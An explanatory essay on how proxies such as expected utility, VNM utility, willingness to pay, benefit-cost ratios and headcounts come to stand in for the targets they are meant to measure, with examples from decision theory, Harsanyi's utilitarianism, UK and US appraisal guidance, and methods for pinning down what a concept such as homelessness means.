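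In evidential decision theory, you weigh each outcome by its probability *given* your choice. The closed box alone has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and both boxes have an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. In causal decision theory, you consider what your choice can cause, and your choice can't change what is in the closed box. If the probability that the million is there is q, the closed box is worth q × 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

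In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential approach, which ranks acts by how welcome the news would be that one was going to perform them. This *news value* is the suspected proxy for the good that an act causes. Acts that rank high on one usually rank high on the other. For example, news that you have taken an effective medicine is good because the medicine will help you. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis objected that evidential theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, which means choosing acts for what they indicate about facts one can't affect.

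A medical example illustrates the complaint. Suppose smoking were harmless, but one gene caused both a liking for smoking and lung cancer. Learning that you will smoke would be bad news, but giving up would not remove the gene. Defenders of evidential theory often reply that people can notice their own craving. Once you know you have the craving, your choice gives no further evidence about the gene, so evidential theory lets you smoke. This reply removes many realistic cases where evidential and causal theory disagree, but not Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is stipulated to stay correlated with the choice.

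Jeffrey responded to the verdict for one box by proposing, in the second edition of his book (1983), that people should choose an option only if it still looks best supposing they have finally decided on it. Someone who has settled on the closed box would still expect $1,000 more from taking both, so taking only the closed box fails his test.

Arif Ahmed defends evidential theory more fully in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), and denies that news value stands in for anything. People who take one box do end up far richer on average. Lewis replied to arguments of this kind that the predictor has set out to reward a foolish choice, and that most of those who took both boxes never had a million to take.

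Ahmed also gives a separating case in which causal theory seems to go wrong. Suppose everything you do has causes in the distant past, and you must accept one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to make you take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays $9 more in either case, and you can't change the past, so causal theory appears to recommend it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 shows that the proposition is false and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. A causal theorist can answer that the comparison is faulty because it includes a $10 win on Bet 1, which the chooser knows is impossible.

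Both sides know exactly which quantity they are maximising and disagree about which one they should maximise. Silent substitution is more likely among people who have never heard of the dispute. For example, a consultant finds that firms that hold staff retreats make higher profits, and recommends a retreat because expected profit is higher given that a firm holds one. If profitable firms hold retreats because they can afford them, following this advice would make the client resemble a profitable firm but might not raise its profits.

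### Coherent preferences and good aims

So far somebody has had to supply a utility function before anyone could maximise it. *Representation theorems* start from preferences instead. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns someone who compares gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
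- *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Continuity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one they prefer.

The theorem states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. This result depends heavily on independence. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* explains that someone who rejects independence can still rank gambles consistently, but need not maximise the expected value of anything. So even the claim that someone with consistent preferences maximises expected utility needs an argument.

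Neth argues that the theorems give very little guidance to people trying to do without proxies. If you obey the axioms, you maximise a utility function without having to write it down. But the axioms place no restriction on what that function looks like, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

The department that counts papers also shows why coherence is a poor test of good aims. If it ranks every gamble by the expected number of papers, its preferences satisfy all four conditions, and its utility function is the paper count. Another department also considers significance, but its members judge it inconsistently, so they prefer plan A to B, B to D and D to A. These preferences violate transitivity, so the second department would fail a test of coherence even though it may well produce better research.

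One could ask an AI system to obey the axioms and also learn what people prefer. Neth thinks this is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions learning someone's preferences and learning their utility function are the same task. Learning preferences also helps only if the preferences are sound. A law student who has come to care only about rankings may have coherent preferences, and a system that learned them would pursue rank.

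Many decision theorists would deny that they have substituted coherence for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. On this view, coherence is one requirement among others and was never meant to guarantee good aims. The substitution occurs when someone takes "this system maximises expected utility" as reassurance about what the system will do. Whether the theorem's utility measures how well a person's life goes is a separate, ethical question.

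### Taking the word "utility" away

In all four cases, we can check the quantity by calling it something plainer than "utility" and asking what would justify maximising it. An insurer with thousands of small, independent policies can justify maximising expected money because its average result will be close to the expected one and no single claim will ruin it, but a household that stakes 40% of everything it owns on one toss can't use that justification. A fund that reinvests all its returns and has no payout deadline can justify maximising growth because it will almost certainly end up ahead, but someone who retires in ten years also has to account for how bad it would be to retire poor.

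The check is less decisive for news value. Those who defend taking only the closed box have to explain why an act's being a good sign is a reason to do it, and will probably point to the people who left with a million. Their opponents, who would take both boxes, have to explain why that record doesn't matter. Removing the term "expected utility" doesn't show who is right, but it stops either side from winning by claiming the term for its own formula.

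One reason to have coherent preferences is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with, but less money. This reason applies equally to a department whose only goal is to publish papers.

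## Checking what is being maximised: examples from ethics and welfare policy

Utilitarians hold that one state of affairs is better than another when it contains more total well-being, which they have long called "utility". The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a measure that represents a person's preferences between gambles, and presented it as a justification of utilitarianism. His critics accuse him of substituting this measure for well-being.

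### What Harsanyi proved

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the classical utilitarians said very little about why we should add up people's well-being. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person and gave no reason for summing, as opposed to, say, giving extra weight to the worst off. Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955. His *aggregation theorem* concerns a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions about gambles:

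1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the *ex ante Pareto* principle.

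It follows that we can choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility scale for each person such that one gamble is better overall than another exactly when it gives a higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use gifts of fruit to show where the sum comes from. Ann might get an apple and Bob a strawberry. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets it. Each gamble gives Ann an even chance of her apple and Bob an even chance of his strawberry, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall. If neither getting fruit has value zero, the first gamble is worth half the value of both getting fruit. The second is worth half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. The value of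 both gifts together must therefore equal the value of Ann's plus the value of Bob's.

People who care about equality can object to the third assumption, because the first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject it. But Harsanyi's best-known critics raise a different problem, which remains even if all three assumptions are true.

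### Whether VNM utility is well-being

To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs the extra premise that each person's VNM utility measures their well-being, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Suppose instead that everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. The table compares two possible outcomes for two people.

| Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Total VNM utility |
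|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian prefers the first row, but if we follow the theorem and add VNM utilities, we prefer the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that a curve like the square root leads to *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is.

The same curve describes how these people should feel about risk. For each of them, a guaranteed 36 units of well-being is better than an even chance of 100 or 0, even though the gamble offers 50 units on average, because the curve gives 36 a value of 6 and the gamble an average value of 5. Harsanyi's extra premise rules this out, because it implies that a guaranteed amount of well-being is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of twice that amount or nothing. The philosopher John Broome, who calls this claim Bernoulli's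 Hypothesis, admits that it looks implausible at first.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that Harsanyi had given no reason to accept the premise. VNM utilities help predict what people will choose under uncertainty, but we don't have to use them when we talk about welfare. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Sen complained that the theorem lacks an independent concept of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. In 1991 the economist John Weymark added that the VNM scale is only a convenience. We could square everyone's utility numbers and still describe the same rankings by taking square roots before adding. Social welfare would then no longer be the plain sum of the utility numbers, although nothing about the people or their gambles had changed.

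If Sen and Weymark are right, Harsanyi based his ethical theory on a proxy, total VNM utility, in place of total well-being, and used the name "utilitarianism" for both. His reply did little to answer the objection, because it assumed that VNM utilities measure welfare. He accused Sen of wanting to choose policies by the sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he thought an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves agrees that Harsanyi didn't grasp Sen's point, but she thinks he had good reason not to.

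### When the target has no definite scale

Greaves imagines a team storing cube-shaped packages in a room with doorways of various widths. One member asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. The question has no right answer until somebody picks a meaning, because the answer is yes for side length and no for the other two.

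Greaves suggests that before decision theory, people could often tell which of two lives was better for the person living it, but had no settled way of saying that one improvement in well-being was twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi had no precise quantity to confuse with VNM utility. He chose one of several meanings that "well-being" already allowed, much as physicists after Einstein had to decide whether "mass" would mean an object's mass at rest or a quantity that grows with its speed. Greaves thinks Harsanyi should have said that he was making this choice.

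Such choices have limits. Greaves gives the example of someone who redefines "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator, and then announces that poverty has been eradicated. A legitimate choice has to be consistent with the true statements people already make using the word.

Greaves's argument depends on nobody having had a definite scale in mind. Sen thought he had one, and said that his numbers came from introspection. Greaves answers that feeling sure a question is meaningful doesn't make it meaningful. She looked for ways to fix a scale for well-being without using gambles and found only three, each of which needs a contentious assumption. One is to count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. This assumes that well-being consists only of happiness, and the count may not match how much a change matters to a person.

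Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several more. In the *time trade-off* method, which health economists use, a state is worth one half if two years in it are as good as one year in good health. Someone with chronic back pain might consider ten years in pain as good as five without it. If the pain-free state counts as 1 and death as 0, life with the pain scores 0.5. The same person might accept an operation that cures the pain only if the risk of dying in surgery were below 30%, so life with the pain would score 0.7 on a VNM scale. Both scales are definite, but they give the same state different values.

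The example names a rival scale, which makes Sen's question whether VNM utility equals well-being more definite. It also makes the question less damaging to Harsanyi, whose theorem was never presented as a result about time trade-offs. A critic who accuses him of changing the subject has to show that "well-being" already meant the rival scale. Greaves thinks that unlikely, although she calls her own view of the word's meaning tentative. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out. But he still found no compelling moral reason to treat the theory's numbers as a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

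Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi in a different way. They suppose that a utilitarian does have an independent scale of well-being, and show that anyone who also accepts Harsanyi's assumptions about gambles must accept that this scale matches VNM utility. The figures in the table show why. A utilitarian who goes by total well-being ranks both (100, 0) and (0, 100) above (36, 36). Suppose a coin toss decides between the first two, and each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person is then better off with a certain 36 than with the toss, so by the third assumption (36, 36) is better overall. But the utilitarian ranks both possible results of the toss above (36, 36), so by the first assumption the toss is better. To avoid the contradiction, the utilitarian has to give up either one of Harsanyi's assumptions or the claim that VNM utility is the square root of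 well-being.

This is a serious problem for a utilitarian who hoped to distinguish well-being from VNM utility. It isn't a problem for Sen, who was not defending utilitarianism and could accept prioritarianism instead. Greaves objects that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume the scale whose existence is in doubt.

Anyone who claims that a proxy has replaced a value therefore has to describe that value in enough detail to determine which option is better by that value when the two diverge. If two people disagree over whether (100, 0) contains more well-being than (36, 36), and neither can say what the units are, no one has made an error yet, because somebody still needs to decide the question.

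A value's vagueness does not excuse a proxy that ranks outcomes in the wrong order, though. Almost any reasonable meaning of "research success" puts six important papers above twelve trivial ones, so a department accused of replacing success with a count of papers cannot defend itself by pointing out that the term never had a precise meaning. Harsanyi's defence works because he and his critics agree on which outcomes are better for each person and differ only over how much better.

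### Getting what one wants and being well off

Harsanyi took the individual rankings in his theorem to be people's preferences. Greaves replaces them with rankings of what is good for each person, because utilitarianism is a theory about what is good. The two rankings can differ, since someone can prefer what is worse for them.

In his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen describes how economists came to overlook this. When someone chooses x over y, economists say the person prefers x, give x a higher utility number, and read that number as the person's welfare. By these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently is pursuing their own welfare. Sen objects to using a single ranking to describe what people choose, what is in their interest and what they think ought to be done.

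Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one", the first replies, and the second points out that he has got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys seeing his friend happy, he has lost nothing. Sen calls this motive *sympathy*. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it right, at some cost to himself, which Sen calls *commitment*. In that case, the preference shown by his choice ranks the small apple above the large one, even though he would be better off with the large one.

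Preferences can also mislead because people adapt them to their circumstances. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having. Sen worried most about people who have learned to want little because they have never had much. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a great famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent but hardly any of the widows did. The survey measured how people saw their own health, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences, but the same resignation could plausibly shape what people ask for. A government that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible could improve its results by persuading people to want less.

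*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) concludes that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, but still defends much of what economists do with preferences. People's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are thinking about their own interests and are reasonably good judges of those interests. On this view, economists can use preferences as a proxy for welfare, provided they check that both conditions hold. The conditions are easier to meet when someone chooses between two brands of shoes than when they vote on a nature reserve they will never visit.

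Many defenders of the preference theory deny that it involves any proxy, because they think well-being just is getting what one wants, once the wants are properly described. Harsanyi counted only "true" preferences, those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm mind, and he excluded malicious ones. Other theorists count only preferences about one's own life, which deals with the example of the boy and the apple. This version of the theory is much harder to refute with examples, but it works less well for someone who knows all the facts and has still given up hoping for anything better. Economists also have less to measure, because nobody can observe what people would want under ideal conditions. They have to use people's actual choices as evidence of it, which in practice leaves them in the same position as Hausman and McPherson's view would.

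Another reply is that officials are worse judges of people's welfare than the people themselves. *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (Dudley, 2023) criticised draft US guidance for using the claim that biases make people unreliable judges of their own welfare to justify regulations that override their choices. The reply is a good reason to defer to people's choices, but it assumes that people can judge their welfare correctly or incorrectly, which they couldn't do if welfare were whatever they chose. Dudley's argument therefore supports using preferences as evidence of welfare, and doesn't settle whether welfare consists in them.

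### What people would pay and what they would gain

Governments often compare policies by *cost-benefit analysis*. Analysts express the gains and losses in money, add them up and prefer the policy with the largest net total. They value many benefits by *willingness to pay*, the most that the people affected would give for them. This creates a new gap between proxy and target, because what people would pay depends on what they can afford.

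Suppose a council can soundproof only one of two flats on a busy road. A cleaner with an income of £15,000 lives in one and would pay at most £300 for the work. A lawyer with an income of £60,000 lives in the other and would pay at most £900. Suppose losing a pound reduces the cleaner's well-being six times as much as it reduces the lawyer's. The most each would pay is the sum whose loss would exactly offset the benefit of the soundproofing. If one unit is the well-being the lawyer loses with each pound, the soundproofing is worth 300 × 6 = 1,800 units to the cleaner and 900 to the lawyer, so the cleaner would benefit twice as much despite being willing to pay only a third as much.

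One answer from defenders of cost-benefit analysis is that the council could soundproof the lawyer's flat and have the lawyer pay the cleaner £500. The lawyer would be £400 ahead and the cleaner would have more than the £300 that quiet is worth to them, so both would prefer this to soundproofing the cleaner's flat. The argument is sound if the lawyer actually pays. Usually nobody arranges the payment, so the cleaner still loses sleep and receives no compensation.

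A stronger defence is that the council should choose whichever project creates the most value in money, while the government helps poorer people through taxes and benefits, which can do so more cheaply than a choice between two flats. The unweighted total is then a proxy that people use knowingly, with the government responsible for what it leaves out. This defence only works if the government does help them. It also can't justify using the unweighted total to judge taxes and benefits themselves, because moving a pound from the lawyer to the cleaner counts as a loss of one pound and a gain of one pound, which leaves the total unchanged. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant that the cost-benefit analysis the White House requires is poorly suited to rules of this kind.

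#### Weighting by income

The direct remedy is to count a pound for more when it goes to someone poorer. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its current guidance on assessing spending proposals, gives a formula for such *distributional weights*:

weight = (median income in the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. If the national median is £30,000, and we treat the cleaner and the lawyer as groups of one, the results are:

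| | Would pay | Weight | Weighted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | £300 | 2.46 | £739 |
| Lawyer | £900 | 0.41 | £366 |

The cleaner now comes first, by about two to one, which matches the difference in well-being.

Weights can overcorrect if analysts apply them to the wrong figures. Suppose the council had no individual bids and valued the soundproofing at £600 for everyone, the average of the two. This already values the cleaner's benefit at more than the cleaner would be willing to pay. If the council also applied the weights, it would count the cleaner's benefit as six times the lawyer's, when it is only twice as large. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses problems with models and data in using weights and recommends further work on the guidance.

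The United States briefly allowed weights of this sort. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the 2003 federal guide to analysing regulations, to let agencies use weights based on the value of an extra dollar at different incomes. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), required the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, and the office did so the following month. Under the 2003 version, agencies are expected to describe separately who gains and who loses.

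CPAC, a conservative advocacy group, had complained that the revision put political goals about distribution ahead of an empirical balance of costs and benefits. An official who can choose the weights may indeed choose them to get a preferred result. But an unweighted total also has weights, all equal to one. Equal weights are correct if the aim is to maximise the money value of what people receive. If the aim is to do people as much good as possible, using them assumes that a pound does the lawyer and the cleaner equal good, which hardly anyone believes.

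To address the worry about manipulation, the UK government requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted estimates side by side. A decision maker can then see that the lawyer's flat ranks higher on one estimate and the cleaner's on the other, and has to give a reason for choosing between them.

#### The ratio in place of the judgement

British officials have also used a summary number in place of a wider judgement. The official aim is value for money, which includes risk, who benefits, and effects that analysts can't value in pounds. The summary number, the *benefit-cost ratio*, divides benefits by costs, counting only those with a money value. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision makers still put too much emphasis on the ratio. The Treasury was reporting on its own system and had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

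The 2026 guidance tells analysts not to reject a proposal because its ratio falls below some threshold, and says that even a proposal with a ratio below one can be good value. This clearly distinguishes the proxy from the target. But most governments ignored the Human Development Index's published warnings, which suggests that stating the distinction may not be enough while the ratio remains the easiest figure to compare.

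The guidance also offers a way to value some benefits without asking what people would pay. Analysts compare how satisfied people in different circumstances say they are with their lives, and express a policy's effect in *WELLBYs*. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If soundproofing raised the cleaner's satisfaction by 0.4 points and the lawyer's by 0.2, their incomes would not affect the comparison. But life satisfaction is also a proxy. Someone who has learned to expect little may report a high score, and the students in the dating survey rated their happiness differently depending on which question came first.

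Distributional weights also have an indefinite target, because the exponent depends on which scale of well-being is meant. Economists have estimated it from people's behaviour towards risk, which gives a VNM scale, and from surveys asking people how happy they are. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) used surveys and got 1.26. In the soundproofing case, the cleaner comes first at any exponent above about 0.79, so the council needn't decide which scale to use. But if the lawyer had bid £1,800, the cleaner would come first at an exponent of 1.3 and the lawyer at 1.26.

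## Establishing what the target concept was meant to be

In the soundproofing example, the council could leave the scale of well-being undecided because the cleaner came first at almost any plausible exponent. But the decision often depends on what the target is, and then somebody has to work out what people meant by it.

Suppose a city council promises to reduce homelessness. Every November, volunteers count the people sleeping outside at night. In one year the count falls from 400 to 250. The council found housing for 100 people, and its wardens drove another 50 to a neighbouring town, where they still sleep outside. Nobody else arrived or left. Has the city reduced homelessness by 150, by 100 or by some other number? To find out what the promise meant, the council can describe the aim without using the word "homelessness", ask what people needed the concept for, construct cases in which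 the possible meanings give different answers, write a definition before choosing a measure, and check that the definition still describes the same thing.

### Describe the aim without its usual word

People who use the same word can easily assume they have the same aim. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends temporarily banning the word. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree makes the air vibrate, Barry says nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they no longer disagree. A ban can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, but that they might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe it without that term.

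Suppose three of the councillors who voted for the same motion have to say what they want without using the words "homeless" or "rough sleeper". One wants nobody to sleep in shop doorways. Another wants nobody to die of cold. The third wants everybody to have a lockable room that no one can take back next week.

Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the banned one. A councillor who switches to "unsheltered" only gives the others a new word to disagree about. It is better to describe what one would expect to see, and to ban any word in the description that also causes trouble. In practice, the councillors can stop when they would all independently sort the same people into the same groups.

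This exercise can show that three councillors want different things, but not which of them has understood the promise correctly. It also works badly on anyone who already mistakes the measure for the aim. Such a person would sincerely say they want volunteers to find fewer people outside in November.

### Ask what people needed the concept for

Philosophers have usually tried to define knowledge by proposing a list of conditions and testing it against examples. Craig (1990) thought this approach had radical defects, and started instead from a hypothesis about what the concept does for people. He imagined a community that doesn't yet have the concept. Its members need true beliefs about their surroundings, and they can look for themselves or ask someone. Those who ask need to tell good informants from bad ones. Craig hypothesized that people developed the concept of knowledge to mark the good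 ones.

He then worked out what a concept with this job would be like and compared it with the one we have. For example, someone who guesses correctly which berries are safe is not a good informant, because nobody could have told in advance that the guess would be right. This would explain why we don't call a lucky guess knowledge.

Craig's proposal doesn't fit the concept of knowledge perfectly. A witness whom everybody distrusts may know who started a fire, although nobody can recognise the witness as a good informant. McBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, is sympathetic to the proposal but thinks some questions must be answered before it can count as an adequate account of the concept. Craig's defenders can plausibly answer that the concept grew beyond its first use, but that means a concept's original purpose doesn't fix what it means now.

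Some philosophers ask what a concept *should* do for us. Sally Haslanger did so in a 2000 paper on gender and race, and her work helped shape *conceptual engineering*, the study of how to assess and improve concepts. Anyone trying to establish what an aim was meant to be has to keep this question separate from Craig's. Otherwise they may attribute to the council a purpose they would like it to have had.

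The city can look up why the council made its promise. Suppose the minutes mention six people who died outside the previous winter and two years of complaints from shopkeepers. Driving 50 people to another town did nothing to prevent deaths from cold, but it dealt with the complaints. If the council had both purposes, the minutes won't show which should prevail. They might even show that only the complaints mattered to the council. In that case the November count was a good measure of what the council wanted all along, and the public promise to reduce homelessness misled people.

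### Construct separating cases in both directions

The experience machine, which Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is probably the best-known separating case in philosophy. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank. In his later version, you would plug in for life and not remember doing so. If only pleasure counts, you should plug in. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

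However, plugging in also means giving up the life you have, and people often prefer, for no good reason, to keep things as they are, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In experiments from 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Only 3 of 24 chose real life when it meant a maximum-security prison, while half did when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard took this as evidence that people mostly prefer whichever life they are used to. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

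The prison result is weak evidence for status quo bias, because a prison gives people an obvious reason to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when the choice was reversed, but doesn't mention the prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, but leaving the machine for Monaco might also mean losing everyone you know, which is a reason to stay other than bias. Basil Smith raised this objection and found some support in his own experiments.

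Weijers tried to remove the default altogether. His participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% said he should choose the machine. Weijers concludes that when cases like Nozick's are made relatively free of bias, they provide no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

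Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that people who recommended the machine to Boris may still value reality but think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia article calls the result severely flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

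Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality in Rowland's version, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure counts has a reason to choose it, just in case. Rowland's result suggests that people think reality might matter, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it. Finding that out requires a case like Nozick's, where choosing reality means giving up pleasure.

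Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they stay in contact with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. If losing touch with reality had been people's only objection to the machine, nearly everyone should have accepted the pill. Some of those who refused may want their feelings to fit their circumstances, which is a different value from contact with reality.

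These experiments suggest how to construct other separating cases. Holding the proxy equal while varying something else shows whether people care about the other thing at all, and making them trade one for the other shows how much they care. It also helps to swap which option is the default and to ask people for their reasons. In Weijers's study, 34% of the participants who rejected the machine had not accepted part of the story, for example because they worried that the machine might break down.

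Even if separating cases show that most people value reality, it doesn't follow that reality makes their lives better. To close that gap, Nozick's supporters have to argue that the best explanation of why people value reality is that it is good for them. The gap matters less to a city that wants to know what its councillors meant, because the city is asking what they were aiming at, not whether the aim was good.

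The councillors could consider three cases:

- Wardens drive 50 people to the next town and the council houses nobody. The count falls by 50.
- The council finds flats for 100 of the 600 people who live in hostels or on friends' sofas. The count stays the same, because the volunteers never count these people.
- The next town drives 50 people who were sleeping on its streets into the city. Has that town reduced homelessness?

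The last case swaps the council's position with its neighbour's. If a councillor says that the neighbour has achieved nothing but that the city's own wardens reduced homelessness, they are probably judging by whose figures improved.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a quicker test, which needs no imagined case. Suppose someone defines "good" as "desired". If the definition were correct, Moore argued, asking whether something desired is good would be as pointless as asking whether something desired is desired. But people can sensibly wonder whether something they desire is good. Moore thought the same was true of any definition of "good", and concluded that the word stands for something simple that nobody can define.

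One of Moore's targets was John Stuart Mill, who had written in *Utilitarianism* that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore replied that "visible" means "can be seen", while "desirable" means "worth desiring". On Moore's reading, Mill had replaced what is good with what people want, and the change was hard to notice because he used the word "desirable". Mill's defenders point out that he wrote of evidence, and that one can treat desire as evidence of what is good without claiming that the two are the same.

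The more general reply to Moore is that a question can seem open even when the definition is correct. If an open question refuted a definition, only obvious definitions could be true. For centuries, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was H₂O. The same can happen when we define a concept. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves long before they had today's exact definition of continuity, and a student who meets that definition may well ask whether it captures what "continuous" means.

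The opposite mistake is also possible. An academic who has judged articles by citations for twenty years may think it silly to ask, "It has a thousand citations, but is it any good?" The question seems silly to them because citations have replaced the old meaning of "good", not because anyone has found the correct analysis of it.

Moore's test is still useful for showing where to look for counterexamples. "The count has fallen to 250, but has homelessness fallen?" is a sensible question, so somebody should try to describe a case where the answer is no, such as the wardens' trip. If a long search had found no such case, the definition might be correct even though the question still felt open.

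### Write the definition before choosing the measure

Once people have described the aim and tested it on cases, they can write a definition. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, a guide for political scientists, distinguish four levels:

- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people associate with a word such as "democracy".
- The *systematised concept* is the particular meaning that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition.
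- *Indicators* are the procedures for giving scores to cases.
- *Scores* are the results.

They want researchers to check scores against the systematised concept, and to discuss separately whether that concept was a good choice. Suppose a resident tells the city that 250 is too low. She may mean that the volunteers missed people sleeping in cars, which the city can address by counting more carefully. Or she may mean that people on friends' sofas should count as homeless, which even a perfect count of people sleeping outside would not address. A city that did the November count without first defining "homelessness" can't easily tell which complaint she is making.

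Researchers who evaluate AI systems often skip the definition too. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that people in machine learning seem to jump straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how to define the concept first, using the example of text in which an AI system demeans social groups. They start by choosing the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they search the research literature for recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. For each pattern, they define a variable equal to the number of times it occurs, and they add the variables up. Last, they decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers should do the counting, and write instructions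 for them.

A colleague might notice that the list of patterns contains no common slurs. More careful annotators would not correct this, because the fault would be in the definition. Adding up the counts is also a judgment about what matters, since it gives a comparison to vermin the same weight as any milder pattern on the list. Because these choices are in writing, people who know nothing about machine learning can object to them, including members of the groups concerned.

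Adcock and Collier think that background concepts usually allow several definitions, but not just any. They advise researchers to justify their choice by the goals of the research, rather than claim that the word rules out every alternative. Looking back on this work, Adcock still defends that advice, but he also discusses an objection from the political scientist Frederic Schaffer. Schaffer finds such definitions one-sided because they favour the meanings that matter to the researcher over those that matter to the people under study. This objection is serious for the city, because its officials might care most about whether someone has a roof, while a woman who stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go would say that she has no home. The officials are unlikely to learn this without asking people like her.

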